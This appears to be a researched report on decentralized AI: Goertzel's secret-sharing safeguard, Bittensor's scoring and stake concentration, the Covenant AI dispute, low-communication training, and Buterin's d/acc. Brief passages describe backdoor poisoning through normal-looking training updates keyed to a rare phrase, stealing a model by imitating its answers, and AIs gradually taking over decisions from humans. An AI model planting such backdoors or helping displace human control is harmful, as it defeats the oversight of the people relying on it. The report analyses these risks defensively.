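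Goertzel then names three weaknesses in his own case. First, a defector needs only a brief lead over the network in one field where harm is irreversible. He imagines terrorists with an AGI a tenth as intelligent as the network, which might still be able to design a catastrophic biological weapon. Second, a determined state might rebuild the network's advantages outside it. Third, he calls the capture of governance an unsolved engineering problem, and his claim about stewardship depends on solving it.

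### Whether a copy would lose the network's advantages

In the first essay, Goertzel claims only that a copy would be weaker than the network. To prevent a catastrophe, a copy must be too weak to cause one. Goertzel states this stricter requirement in the sequel, *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*. He supposes that a stand-alone system becomes capable of catastrophe at some level, θ. The best system an attacker could extract or reconstruct with a given budget and amount of time must stay below θ, even though the whole network is far above it.

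He proposes to do this by protecting one component, the part of Hyperon that chooses which step of reasoning to take next. Computers carry out logical steps easily, but the number of possible steps is huge, and choosing well takes long experience in many fields. Goertzel would divide this learned skill among many machines by secret sharing. For example, three people could share the number 12 by holding 30, −25 and 7. The pieces add up to 12, but anyone missing a piece can't tell the total. With a related technique called secure multiparty computation, the machines would work out the next step together without assembling the whole skill in one place, so there would be no complete file to steal. For the most dangerous requests, a broad group of machines, chosen to match the fields of knowledge involved, would have to cooperate, while ordinary reasoning would remain unencrypted and take little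 computation.

If this worked, it would be joint control, like the safe that needs five people's keys. It would also be much less open than Goertzel's first essay suggests. Nobody would be able to read the most valuable part of the system in full, which is in tension with his case for observability. He plans an audit layer with cryptographic proofs that disclose selected facts, but outsiders would learn less from proofs about a hidden skill than from the skill itself.

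Goertzel argues that this protection would reduce performance only slightly. Suppose several ways of reasoning perform within a small margin, ε, of the best one, and at least one of them works only when spread across the network. Choosing that one lowers performance by at most ε. But Goertzel also supposes that a portable way of reasoning lies within the same margin. Anyone who developed the portable one independently would have a system nearly as capable as the network, without needing it. The obstacle is the expense of relearning everything. That expense may not be very high if Hyperon really runs on ordinary machines, so success on chokepoint would make forkability worse.

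Goertzel acknowledges other limits. An attacker could watch the network's answers for long enough to train an imitation, which he calls the real remaining attack. He would respond by limiting queries and using a skill that keeps changing. A properly authorized group could still ask for something terrible. The protection would also be incomplete until the network had accumulated enough shared experience. He also warns that "a quorum is no protection if you can manufacture the quorum," since one person who secretly runs enough of the machines would not need anyone else's agreement.

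Nobody can yet measure any of this on Hyperon. Bittensor, an older and larger token network, does offer evidence on the last problem.

### How Bittensor scores and pays for AI

*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) quotes Bittensor's statement that it is "like Bitcoin in many ways", with a token that resists censorship and "miners" who can work anonymously from anywhere. The token, TAO, also has Bitcoin's limit of 21 million units and periodic halvings of new supply. But anyone can immediately check whether the answer to a Bitcoin puzzle is right, while the quality of an AI's summary is a matter of judgment. Bittensor therefore needs judges and a rule for how much each judge's opinion counts.

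The network consists of subnets, each a market for one kind of work, such as generating text or storing data. A subnet's creator defines the task and how to test it. Miners do the work, and validators send them requests and score the results. Every 360 blocks, or about 72 minutes, the blockchain combines the scores. For each miner it finds the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake support, and it cuts any higher score down to that ceiling. It then multiplies each validator's remaining score by that validator's stake and adds up the results. In symbols, miner *j*'s total is

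R_j = Σ_i S_i · min(W_ij, C_j),

where S_i is validator *i*'s stake, W_ij is the score that validator *i* gave, and C_j is the ceiling. The miner's pay is proportional to this total.

Suppose one validator holds 60 percent of the stake and two others hold 20 percent each. If the large validator scores a miner 2 out of 10 and the others score it 9, the ceiling is 2 and the miner gets 2. If the large validator gives 9 and the others give 2, the ceiling is 9 and the miner gets 6.2. The rule protects against inflated scores from validators with a minority of the stake, but not from a majority, which a single validator can hold.

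Miners receive 41 percent of a subnet's new tokens, validators and their backers another 41 percent, and the subnet's creator 18 percent. A validator earns more if it has more stake and if, over time, it has favored miners that the rest of the subnet also rewards. People who own TAO but don't want to judge miners' work themselves can delegate it to a validator for a share of the earnings.

These formulas don't measure safety. Validators score whatever work a subnet's creator wants done, which could include safety work if the creator chose to pay for finding dangerous flaws. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, describes how a validator scored participants' proposed changes to the language model Covenant-72B during its training on Bittensor and selected which ones to use. Those scores concern contributions to training, not what someone might do with the finished model. The payment rule may even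 discourage caution. If only one validator notices that a popular miner's model gives dangerous answers and marks it down, that validator's claim on the miner's success shrinks, and its income probably falls too.

The division of money among subnets doesn't depend on safety either. Until February 2025, the 64 largest validators decided it. Then Bittensor gave each subnet its own token and let the market decide (Maymin, 2026, *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*). At first a subnet's share of new TAO followed its token's price, and since November 2025 it has followed the net flow of investment. Under both rules, subnets that attract more investment receive more TAO.

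Maymin, who co-owns a project on Bittensor, also found that token price gains depend partly on the size of a subnet's trading pool. When new TAO goes into the pool, the token's price rises by about twice the amount added divided by the pool's size. Ten TAO would raise the price by about 2 percent in a pool of 1,000 TAO, but by only 0.02 percent in a pool of 100,000. Over 406 days, the tokens of small subnets outperformed those of large ones by an average of 1.01 percent a day. A rising token price is therefore weak evidence that a subnet does good work, and even weaker evidence that the work is safe.

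### Who holds the stake

Lui and Sun measured control of Bittensor from its public ledger. They collected 6.7 million daily records of 121,567 wallets (blockchain accounts) in all 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the top 1 percent of wallets held 90 percent of the stake. They held less than half in only three subnets. In over half of the subnets, fewer than 1 percent of wallets could have formed a majority and so set the ceilings on everyone's scores.

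Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralized-AI company, so they had some reason to find fault with the market leader, but their data are public and anyone can repeat the calculation. A bigger difficulty is that most of the wallets counted belong to miners, whose stake has no weight in the scoring. Among validators alone, the top 1 percent held a median of 66 percent, which is less extreme but still a majority. Percentages of wallets can also make a coalition sound larger than it is. A subnet now has room for at most 256 participants at a time, so 1 or 2 percent of a full subnet is about three to five participants.

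One person can own several wallets, so Ovezik, Karakostas and colleagues warn in *SoK: Measuring Blockchain Decentralization* that wallet counts can mislead unless researchers first group wallets by owner. They also show that choices such as leaving out small wallets can change the result substantially, and that a blockchain with many participants doesn't necessarily have widely spread control. If large holders each used several wallets, Lui and Sun's figures understate Bittensor's concentration. The figures overstate the concentration of ownership if a large validator voted with tokens delegated by thousands of people, though the validator still cast those votes.

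Lui and Sun's best-known finding, that miners' rewards track stake more than performance, should be read with caution. Miners' rewards had a correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.8 with stake and 0.1 to 0.3 with performance. They conclude that stake drives miners' earnings, but the payment formula they give doesn't include a miner's own stake. The same correlation would appear if miners who earn well left their earnings staked. Their measure of performance is also how far validators agree about a miner, which may differ from how good the miner's work is. The evidence is clearer for validators, whose rewards correlated with stake at 0.80 to 0.95, because the formula does pay validators for stake.

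Concentration was lower in larger and older subnets, so some of it may fade with time. Lui and Sun also tested a remedy that caps each wallet's counted stake at the level of the 88th percentile wallet. In their simulation, the share of wallets needed for a majority rose from 1 or 2 percent to about 20 percent. But a rich holder could get around the cap by dividing the stake among many wallets, the weakness that Clifton and colleagues pointed out in 2022.

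The data end the day before the February 2025 reform, which Lui and Sun expected to change the results. Maymin's study covers the period after the reform, when the number of subnets grew to 128, but it examines prices and doesn't count how many wallets control each subnet. Disrupts' *Yuma hits $200m staked on Bittensor as AI-crypto rails draw enterprise*, based on a more recent company announcement, reports that a single firm, DCG's subsidiary Yuma, had over $200 million staked on the network. The total value of all TAO was about $3.4 billion in March 2026.

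### The Covenant dispute

On April 9, 2026, Covenant AI, the developer of Covenant-72B, announced that it was leaving Bittensor. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, wrote that the network's central promise, that no single entity controls it, "is a lie". Three people, known as the triumvirate, managed the keys for upgrading the network. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Dare called this arrangement "decentralization theatre" and said that Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, kept effective control over the triumvirate and deployed changes whenever he liked. The price of TAO, Bittensor's token, fell from $338 to $285 within two hours.

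Dare also accused Steeves of punishing Covenant by suspending token payments to its subnets, taking away its power to moderate its own channels, deprecating its infrastructure, and selling tokens conspicuously during their disagreements. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Steeves replied the next day that he could not suspend payments. He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's subnets because the subnets weren't running, and that the sales came to less than 1 percent of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He also said he had briefly stopped Dare from deleting posts, which Steeves described as honest criticism, before restoring that power. He said he didn't know what the accusation about infrastructure meant.

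The two accounts of the payments conflict less than they seem to. Under the rules in force since November 2025, selling a subnet's tokens reduces the new TAO it receives. Steeves could therefore have cut Covenant's income by selling a large holding, without "any privilege beyond what normal TAO holders have". He presented this as a defense, and it does answer the charge that he had a secret way to cut payments, but it also shows how much power the rules give to large holders.

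He didn't answer the broader charge about the triumvirate, and on that point Dare has support from within the network. In June 2026, Taostats' *Decentralized governance* described a reform meant to take all decisions about the blockchain away from "a centralized team at the Opentensor Foundation", the organization behind Bittensor. The reform would have been unnecessary if those decisions had already been decentralized. This doesn't establish that Steeves acted out of spite.

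Others accused Dare in turn. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism*, from a Bittensor community site, says that Dare sold everything within hours of denouncing the network, and asks whether this was a $10 million "rug pull", in which insiders cash out and abandon a project. In TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit*, Will Squires, who co-founded a company that runs three other subnets, defends Steeves by saying that he funded Dare's project, hired its first team members and wrote its first payment rules. Squires meant this as evidence of generosity, but it is also evidence that one of the network's most prominent independent projects started out dependent on Steeves, the network's co-founder.

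After Covenant left, its owner key still entitled it to 18 percent of its subnets' new tokens, because nobody could change the key. TAO Daily's *Bittensor Community Presses Const on the Conviction Upgrade* describes a fix that Steeves proposed, called "conviction". Holders would lock up a subnet's tokens for a set time, and those with the most stake over the longest period could take over ownership. The rule would apply first to Covenant's three subnets. Like Ethereum's decision in 2016 to return stolen money, this would be a real correction by a network without an owner. But Steeves, the co-founder whom Dare accused of controlling the network, designed the rule and chose where it would apply first.

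The code for the wider reform was still unfinished on June 11. Under the reform, a curated group of 20 people would propose changes, and two of the three members of the triumvirate would have to approve a proposal within seven days or it would fail. The owners of the top 16 subnets and the top 16 validators would then review approved proposals. This would spread decisions more widely than before, but any two members of the triumvirate could block a change by doing nothing.

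### What token holders gain from the safety claim

A token can be a means of payment, a vote and an investment at once. Its holders profit when other people want it, so they benefit from any story that makes the network seem important, especially one about protecting humanity from dangerous AI. VentureBeat's *SingularityNET CEO says we need to democratize AI to survive it* illustrates this connection by reporting both Goertzel's mission and a token sale in which demand was several times the supply.

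Prices can respond to such stories before anyone has tested them. Mafrur cites research showing that in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, AI-related tokens gained as much as 41 percent beyond what would be expected from overall market movements. ChatGPT is a closed product that doesn't run on any of them. TAO's price rose 90 percent in a rally that Covenant-72B helped drive, and fell when Dare called the network a fraud. The drop might reflect the loss of a major developer as much as doubts about decentralization. Either way, holders who sold just before the announcement did better than those who waited to see whether Dare was right.

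Shareholders of closed laboratories have a similar reason to call their companies safe, but in token networks the investors are also the voters. Suppose a Bittensor subnet were about to finish a model that might help people build weapons, and someone proposed a delay. The delay could lower the token's price, and the largest holders, who would lose the most, would also have the most votes. A catastrophe would hurt them more than a delay, but anyone who saw it coming could vote against the delay and sell their tokens first.

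## Training one model on many people's machines

Since 2024 several companies have tried to train AI models on computers that belong to different people and communicate over the internet. They argue that if training a large model no longer requires a giant data center, a few rich companies will no longer control AI. Their methods descend from federated learning, which had the narrower purpose of keeping people's data private.

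### Federated learning

Google researchers designed federated learning for phones. The text people type could train a language model to predict their next word, and their photos could train an image model to pick out good ones, but much of this data is private, and there is a lot of it. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore et al., 2016) proposed leaving the data on the phones, training a model on each phone, and averaging the models on a server.

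The average counts each participant in proportion to its data. If participant *k* has n_k of the n training examples and finishes with weights w_k, the new model is

w_new = Σ_k (n_k / n) · w_k.

Suppose three hospitals have 600, 300 and 100 patient records, and local training sets one of the model's weights to 2, 3 and 5 respectively. Averaging these values in proportion to the number of records gives a new weight of 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 5, or 2.6. In tests on five kinds of model and four datasets, this kind of averaging needed 10 to 100 times fewer exchanges than sending an update after every training step.

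"Decentralized" in the paper's title describes only the data. A phone's owner gains some privacy but has no more say over the model than any other customer.

### From private data to shared ownership

Startups made bigger promises when they applied the same averaging to computing power. In its April 2024 launch announcement, Prime Intellect said anyone would be able to help train open models and "share in their ownership and benefits". In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) of Pluralis Research present their company's system as a route to "collectively trained, collectively owned models". In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) give the reasoning behind such promises: "whoever controls the largest clusters controls the frontier".

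Most people can't afford the clusters used for training, and pooling smaller machines would lower that barrier. But one company can still make all the decisions about a model trained on many people's machines.

Private data was the original reason for the method, but the best-known projects no longer use it. Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B, two of the main runs of 2026, both used public text that the organizers had prepared. Kryś and colleagues think decentralized training could eventually use conversations or car sensor records that their owners won't hand to an AI company. That would be an advantage over ordinary training, but neither run tested it.

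### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

In ordinary training, all the machines combine their results after every step. Links inside a data center can carry up to 3.2 terabits per second, while the contributors to Prime Intellect's first large run had between 500 megabits and 4 gigabits. Low-communication training gets around this by letting separate machines work alone for many steps between exchanges. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, set out the best-known method, DiLoCo, which works in rounds:

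1. All participants start from the same weights, θ.
2. Participant *i* trains alone for H steps on its own share of the data and arrives at new weights, θ_i.
3. It sends the others the difference, θ − θ_i.
4. The participants average the *k* differences: Δ = (1/k) Σ_i (θ − θ_i).
5. An outer update uses Δ to move the shared weights, and everyone starts the next round from there.

If a weight starts at 10 and two participants end at 8 and 9, the differences are 2 and 1, which average 1.5. The simplest outer update subtracts that average to give 8.5, the same result as federated averaging if the two participants had equal amounts of data. DiLoCo adds momentum, so a weight that has been falling for several rounds falls somewhat further than the latest average alone would take it.

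For INTELLECT-1, participants trained alone for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, before each exchange. They also rounded every number they sent from four bytes to one. Exchanging a hundredth as often and sending a quarter as much data each time cut the traffic 400-fold.

Larger models need more compression. At 2 bytes per weight, an update for a model with 72 billion weights is 144 gigabytes, which takes about 3.2 hours to send at 100 megabits per second. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports 146-fold compression for its own method, which would cut the time to about 79 seconds.

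Their method sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. Participants keep most of what they leave out and add it to the next round's changes, so a small change that keeps recurring is eventually sent. Each group of 4,096 changes then takes 896 bits instead of the 131,072 needed with 4-byte numbers, which gives the 146-fold reduction. Compared with the 2-byte numbers in the example, the reduction is only 73-fold, and the update takes about 158 seconds instead of hours.

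Each participant must also download everyone else's updates, up to 19 files totaling about 37 gigabytes. Lidin and colleagues report that a whole exchange took 70 seconds on average, over connections of at most 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. At those speeds the upload alone would take over two minutes and the downloads about ten, so they probably meant megabytes per second. If so, participants needed connections of about 4 gigabits per second, which few homes have.

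### What these groups have trained

INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters (another word for weights) and learned from 1 trillion tokens, which here are words or pieces of words, not units of cryptocurrency. Thirty companies and individuals on three continents lent machines, and at most 14 machines, with 112 chips in total, worked at once. Nous Research's Consilience has 40 billion parameters and uses a different method, in which machines exchange heavily compressed updates at every step. Both projects chose their participants in advance.

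Covenant-72B was open to anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-center chips. Covenant AI ran it on Bittensor, the token network it left in April 2026. On average about 17 participants contributed to each round, with a maximum of 20, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. Lidin and colleagues put these models and some centrally trained ones through the same tests:

| Model | Trained | Parameters | Text tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag |
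|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 32.7% | 70.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | In a data center | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 41.7% | 76.2% |
| Consilience | Over the internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 24.2% | 63.7% |
| LLM360 K2 | In a data center | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 65.5% | 82.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | In a data center | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 65.6% | 84.3% |
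| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 67.1% | 80.6% |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Both offer four choices, so guessing scores about 25 percent. Consilience, tested at the end of its first run, did no better than guessing on MMLU. INTELLECT-1 scored below a smaller 2023 model trained on twice as much text. Covenant-72B is the first in the table to score about as well as centrally trained models of similar size, doing better on academic questions and worse on everyday ones. The models learned from different data, so these scores can't isolate the effect of training over the internet, but they do show that it doesn't ruin a model the size of Covenant-72B.

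Prime Intellect's later models took a different approach. INTELLECT-2 is a 32-billion-parameter model that the company trained further by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. According to *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025), outside contributors generated the attempts, which take most of the computing, while trusted central machines calculated the changes to the weights. The paper reports an improvement on QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though the decentralized method may not be the cause.

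The company went back to a single cluster for INTELLECT-3. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues trained the model on 512 linked chips, starting from a base model by the Chinese company Z.ai (*INTELLECT-3*, 2025). It solved 90.8 percent of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, but that score is not evidence that training over the internet works.

The newest large experiment, Pluralis-8B, ran from May 14 to June 23, 2026 and addressed a weakness of DiLoCo. Toth and Oprisa point out that under federated averaging and its relatives every participant must hold the whole model, which is why joining Covenant-72B required eight data-center chips. Pluralis split its 8.6-billion-parameter model into seven consecutive parts. Each machine held one part, ran a piece of text through it, compressed the result 100-fold and sent it on for the next part, so most contributors could join with one high-end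 gaming or workstation graphics card.

330 outside machines contributed, about 60 at a time. For each unit of chip capacity, the run processed 63 percent as much text as a centralized cluster training a similar model. The model's prediction errors stayed slightly above those of a centrally trained reference, which ran for less than half as long. But Avraham and colleagues used the same compression for the reference, so the comparison shows that unreliable machines did little harm, but not how much harm the compression did.

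### The distance to the largest models

Covenant-72B matched Llama 2, which was more than two and a half years old by then. A common estimate of six operations per parameter per text token puts Covenant-72B's training at about 4.8 × 10^23 operations. According to the survey *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion text tokens with 16,000 chips. By the same estimate, that model, released in 2024, took about 77 times as much computing as Covenant-72B.

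Even among open projects, the largest training runs are centralized. Marin, whose organizers publish their code, experiments and training logs as they go, began training a 535-billion-parameter model in September 2026 on chips donated by a foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife. The model uses only 23 billion of its parameters for each token. Based on the figures in Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the run needs about five times as much computation as training Covenant-72B.

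Avraham and colleagues argue that slow connections should matter less as models grow. Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data that passes from one part to the next but quadruples the calculation within each part, so machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting. There may also be plenty of willing contributors. Pluralis received requests to join its training run from 612 internet addresses and never admitted 404 of them, mostly because the run was full. Kryś and colleagues mention Folding@home, a volunteer biology project that gathered about 280,000 graphics chips at its peak, but caution that AI training is a very different kind of work.

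Even if no technical obstacles remained, volunteers could build much better models than they do now and still fall further behind companies with giant clusters, because those companies can adopt every one of these methods. A technique that lets volunteers pool a few hundred chips also lets a rich company pool several hundred thousand. Kryś and colleagues expect companies to use low-communication training to link data centers when no single site has enough electricity.

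### Does the data stay private?

Keeping records on a phone or in a hospital prevents the simplest leak, in which someone copies the central database. But each model update is calculated from those records, and its recipient can sometimes work out what they contain. Suppose a model predicts blood pressure as a constant plus a weight times the patient's age, and a clinic trains it for one step on one patient. That step changes the constant by the learning rate times the error, and the weight by that amount times the patient's age. If the constant falls by 0.002 and the weight falls by 0.1, the patient's age is 0.1 / 0.002 = 50.

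When an update comes from thousands of patients and many training steps, each patient's effect is much harder to separate out, though the update still contains information about them. Participants can add random noise, which hides individuals better but makes the model less accurate. They can also mask their updates. If one hospital adds a secret random number to its update and another subtracts the same number from its own, the server receives two meaningless updates, but their sum is correct.

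Masking creates a problem for open projects, because a server that can't see individual updates can't easily tell which ones are harmful. Covenant-72B gave up privacy so that updates could be inspected. Participants posted their updates where all the others could download them, and a participant got a negative score if its update improved the model more on random text than on its assigned text. This rule catches people who copy someone else's work, but it would also tend to penalize a hospital that trained on its own records. The check that makes it safe to admit strangers therefore works against the use Google's researchers invented the method for.

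### Harmful updates and missing machines

A simple average gives no protection against a participant who lies. If nineteen participants report a change of 1 and the twentieth reports −1,000, the average is about −49. Robust averaging replaces the mean with a statistic that extreme values affect less, such as the median. In this example the median is still 1, and it stays there until half the participants are dishonest.

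Covenant AI used a milder version, scaling updates by their typical size so that a huge one couldn't outweigh the rest. The network's validator also checked whether each update in a sample made the model better at predicting text, and kept a running ranking of participants. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates each round and 16.9 had theirs accepted.

These defenses work best against crude sabotage. A patient attacker could send updates of normal size that improve prediction on ordinary text while training the model to misbehave when a rare phrase appears. The validator's small samples would probably never contain the phrase. One attacker could also enter under several names, although supplying eight B200 chips for each would be expensive. In federated learning, where participants' data differ, updates from an honest clinic with unusual patients may look like an attacker's. A rule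 that discards outliers would then make the model worse for those patients.

Contributed samples are easier to check than contributed updates, because checking that someone did a specified calculation is a much narrower task than judging whether a change to a model's weights is good. For INTELLECT-2, trusted validators could confirm that a contributor's work came from the right model by recomputing parts of it, up to 100 times faster than the contributor had produced it. The system also assigned the problems, so contributors couldn't pick easy ones.

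Robustness against breakdowns has better support. Outside machines left the Pluralis run 607 times, sometimes many at once, and after the largest departure the model recovered within a few thousand steps. But in Toth and Oprisa's simulations of slow networks, a small model did as well as usual when 86 percent of updates arrived in time and clearly worse when only 22 percent did. The projects also kept some single points of failure. All of Covenant-72B's updates went through Cloudflare's storage service, and Pluralis relied on its own machines for the first and last parts of the model.

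### Who makes the decisions

*Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), a survey, calls collaborative training "a more democratic approach". It is more democratic in that more people can take part, but participants in these runs didn't get a vote.

Covenant AI chose the training text, the model design and the training schedule. When fewer participants than expected turned up, the team extended the schedule, and when progress stalled late in the run, it reduced the size of the outer updates. Contributors could leave, and losing several at once would have slowed the run, but the rewards were set to attract replacements quickly. Covenant AI then published the weights under a license that lets anyone use them, so contributors had the same rights over the model as people who had contributed nothing.

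Pluralis controlled its run even more tightly. The company operated the single service that admitted machines, assigned each one a part of the model, and could expel a machine by not renewing its credentials. Only the company's own machines calculated the averages. Pluralis also had machines holding each of the seven parts, so it had every piece of the model, although Avraham and colleagues write that "no single party ever possesses the full weights". They acknowledge elsewhere that "this run was not decentralized" and describe operation without a central organizer as a goal.

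Their longer-term plan is to make the weights impossible to extract from the machines that hold them, so that the model could run only on the network. If that worked, contributors could have lasting joint control, which publishing the weights rules out. They would still need a way to agree on what the model may do, or the company that admits machines to the network would remain the gatekeeper.

Marin, by comparison, uses centralized computing but has an open process. Outsiders can follow the experiments and read the training logs during the run, and the organizers published a prediction of the model's test score before training finished. Someone worried about what a developer is building learns more from those records than from knowing that the chips belong to 70 people. Marin's organizers still make the decisions, but others can see them and object while there is time to change them.

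None of these methods determines the finished model's values or abilities. The organizers supply DiLoCo with both the data and the measure of error. The same five steps would work equally well for training a model on medical textbooks or on instructions for making weapons. More computing power and better data would make the model more capable, regardless of who owned the machines.

Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B to behave as an assistant only after the shared run had ended. It did this outside the network, fine-tuning the model on 14.8 billion text tokens that it chose itself. Lidin and colleagues report benchmarks of that version's knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following, but none that test whether it refuses dangerous requests.

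## Vitalik Buterin's case for decentralized defense

Token networks spread payments and votes, and low-communication training spreads computing work, but neither makes it harder to use the resulting model in an attack. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, thinks advocates of decentralized AI give too little attention to this problem. His alternative, d/acc, calls for speeding up technologies that defend people without concentrating power.

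Buterin introduced his case for decentralized defense in November 2023, a month after the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto for technology and free markets, and while OpenAI was in turmoil over whether it was moving too fast. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) agreed with Andreessen that technology had done enormous good, citing a century of rising life expectancy. But he argued that the pursuit of profit wouldn't automatically lead people to develop the right technologies. He also objected that both sides of the AI debate had too many plans for "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power" (quoted in Unchained).

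The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential. "Differential" means that some technologies should advance faster than others.

### Why defense and freedom go together

In a follow-up essay, *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argues that decentralized and democratic societies do best when defense is easy. When attacking is easier, he expects a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest. His examples are Switzerland and Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, where people long lived beyond the reach of states. He has also contrasted island powers, which could value trade and openness, with the Mongolian steppe, where people had to conquer or be conquered.

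These examples don't prove much, because Japan is also a group of islands and military rulers governed it for centuries. But the argument depends only on a weaker claim, that people who can't protect themselves will look for someone powerful to protect them.

Buterin's d/acc favors defenses that many people can own and operate for themselves. He rejects the model of medieval lords and their castles. A castle is an excellent defense, but it belongs to one person, and everyone who shelters there depends on him.

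### Four fields of defense

Buterin divides defense into four fields: biological, physical, cyber and information. As an example of biological defense, he imagines a new virus in 2042. Within a day after scientists publish its genetic sequence, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it from a single breath. Most people do nothing special and rely on the filters already cleaning indoor air. About 60 percent put on a mask if their tester beeps and stay home if they test positive. The outbreak is over two months later.

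Decentralized defense could work against an epidemic because an epidemic shrinks once each case causes fewer than one new case on average. Suppose each patient would normally infect three people, and filters cut that to two. If the 60 percent who follow the rule infect nobody, the average falls to 0.8. The epidemic then shrinks without anyone forcing the other 40 percent to comply, which is an advantage over repairs to open-weight models, since those fail against the people who refuse to install them.

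For physical defense, solar panels and batteries can keep a clinic running when an attack takes down the power grid. For cyber defense, Buterin looks to formal verification, in which programmers prove mathematically that software does what its specification requires. A proof can rule out whole classes of security holes, but it can't catch mistakes in the specification itself.

Buterin's example of decentralized defense against misinformation is Community Notes, which adds corrections and context to posts on the social network X. A note appears when enough people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. No editor decides what is true, and one political camp can't publish a note just by outnumbering the other.

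None of these defenses requires anyone to publish a powerful model's weights. But some defensive tools are harder to classify. Buterin wants tools that lend themselves more to building and protection than to destruction. An air filter meets that standard much more clearly than an AI that finds security holes so that their owners can fix them. The filter can't infect anyone, but a thief could use the same AI to find holes to exploit.

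### What goes wrong without one of the parts

Buterin defends the combination by considering what happens when people drop decentralization, acceleration or defense.

Buterin argues that without decentralization, the authority meant to provide safety may itself become the danger. He cites the COVID-19 pandemic, writing that research funded by several governments may have caused it and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spread through the air. The second example is stronger because the origin of the virus is still in dispute. It shows how a central authority's error can mislead everyone who relies on it, even if nobody there means any harm.

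Dropping acceleration means trying to slow technology down in general. Buterin objects that people would lose the benefits of progress during the delay, and that whoever cheats most would get ahead. He grants that restraint can work for a time, as it has with nuclear weapons. Many people seem willing to accept a delay. In polls he ran in 2023, Buterin asked whether a technology too dangerous for general use should go to a monopoly or be delayed ten years. Respondents on three platforms overwhelmingly chose the delay, whichever of three monopolists he named. But they had chosen to answer Buterin's polls, and probably distrusted central authority more than most people do.

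Buterin describes d/acc without defense as decentralized accelerationism. He says its supporters include some admirers of "decentralized AI" and people who use the d/acc label but say their focus is "OFFENSE". He concedes that their approach may prevent a dictatorship by the group they fear most. But if attacking is easier than defending, he sees a constant risk that either a catastrophe happens or someone poses as everyone's protector and stays in power permanently.

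The risk of catastrophe grows with the number of independent actors who can cause one. Suppose 10,000 groups each have a one-in-10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe through malice or carelessness. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 63 percent a year. Defenses that stop 99 of every 100 attempts or accidents would cut this to about 1 percent, and so would taking the technology away from all but 100 of the groups. A society without good defenses will therefore be under heavy pressure to restrict the technology, and whoever enforces the restriction becomes the protector Buterin warns about.

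This is a serious problem for projects that reward people for building or running AI regardless of what it does. If such a network spreads dangerous capabilities, it may create demand for the central control its founders wanted to avoid. The argument applies much less to networks whose models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, which probably describes all the existing ones.

Buterin's other criticism is that undefended decentralization has no good way to stop AIs from taking power from humans as a whole. Imagine a thousand companies of equal size, each with its own AI. Any company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to competitors that don't. All thousand could eventually hand their decisions to AIs, even if no company dominated the others and no AI rebelled. Dividing ownership more evenly would not prevent this, because the pressure comes from competition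 among the owners.

Buterin's own answer is to build AI tools that respond to people's intentions and to avoid building highly autonomous agents. Later, devices that read signals from muscles or the brain would speed up communication between people and AI, until superintelligence became a close combination of humans and machines. This would keep people involved only if the combination performed at least as well as AI alone. Otherwise the same competition would push people out. Air filters and verified software would not stop people from gradually giving up control in this way.

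### The objection from short timelines

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people working on AI safety. They told him that his defenses would be fine if strong AI were 50 years away. But if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, they said, there isn't time to rebuild ventilation systems and rewrite the world's software, so governments will have to slow down the dangerous work too.

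The objection has become stronger since he reported it in January 2025. Nearly two years later, Buterin observed in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that AI had gone from chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis.

Buterin was wary of relying on regulation. Because California's SB 1047 had such high cost thresholds, he had disagreed with critics who called it a threat to open source. He later concluded that the bill was too closely tailored to the technology of its day. DeepSeek soon produced a leading model for a reported $6 million, far below the bill's $100 million threshold. He also thought that a superintelligence disaster would most likely come from a military, and governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety rules.

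His first proposal was liability, which lets people who suffer damage sue those responsible. He preferred to start with the users of an AI system, because they decide what it does. A company that must pay for the damage its AI causes has a reason to choose one that stays under its control. Many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe, so he would also consider making developers liable, along with deployers, who offer AI as a service. He suggested that the law put a sort of tax on control. People could build things they don't control, but those who keep control would have to use part of it for public purposes.

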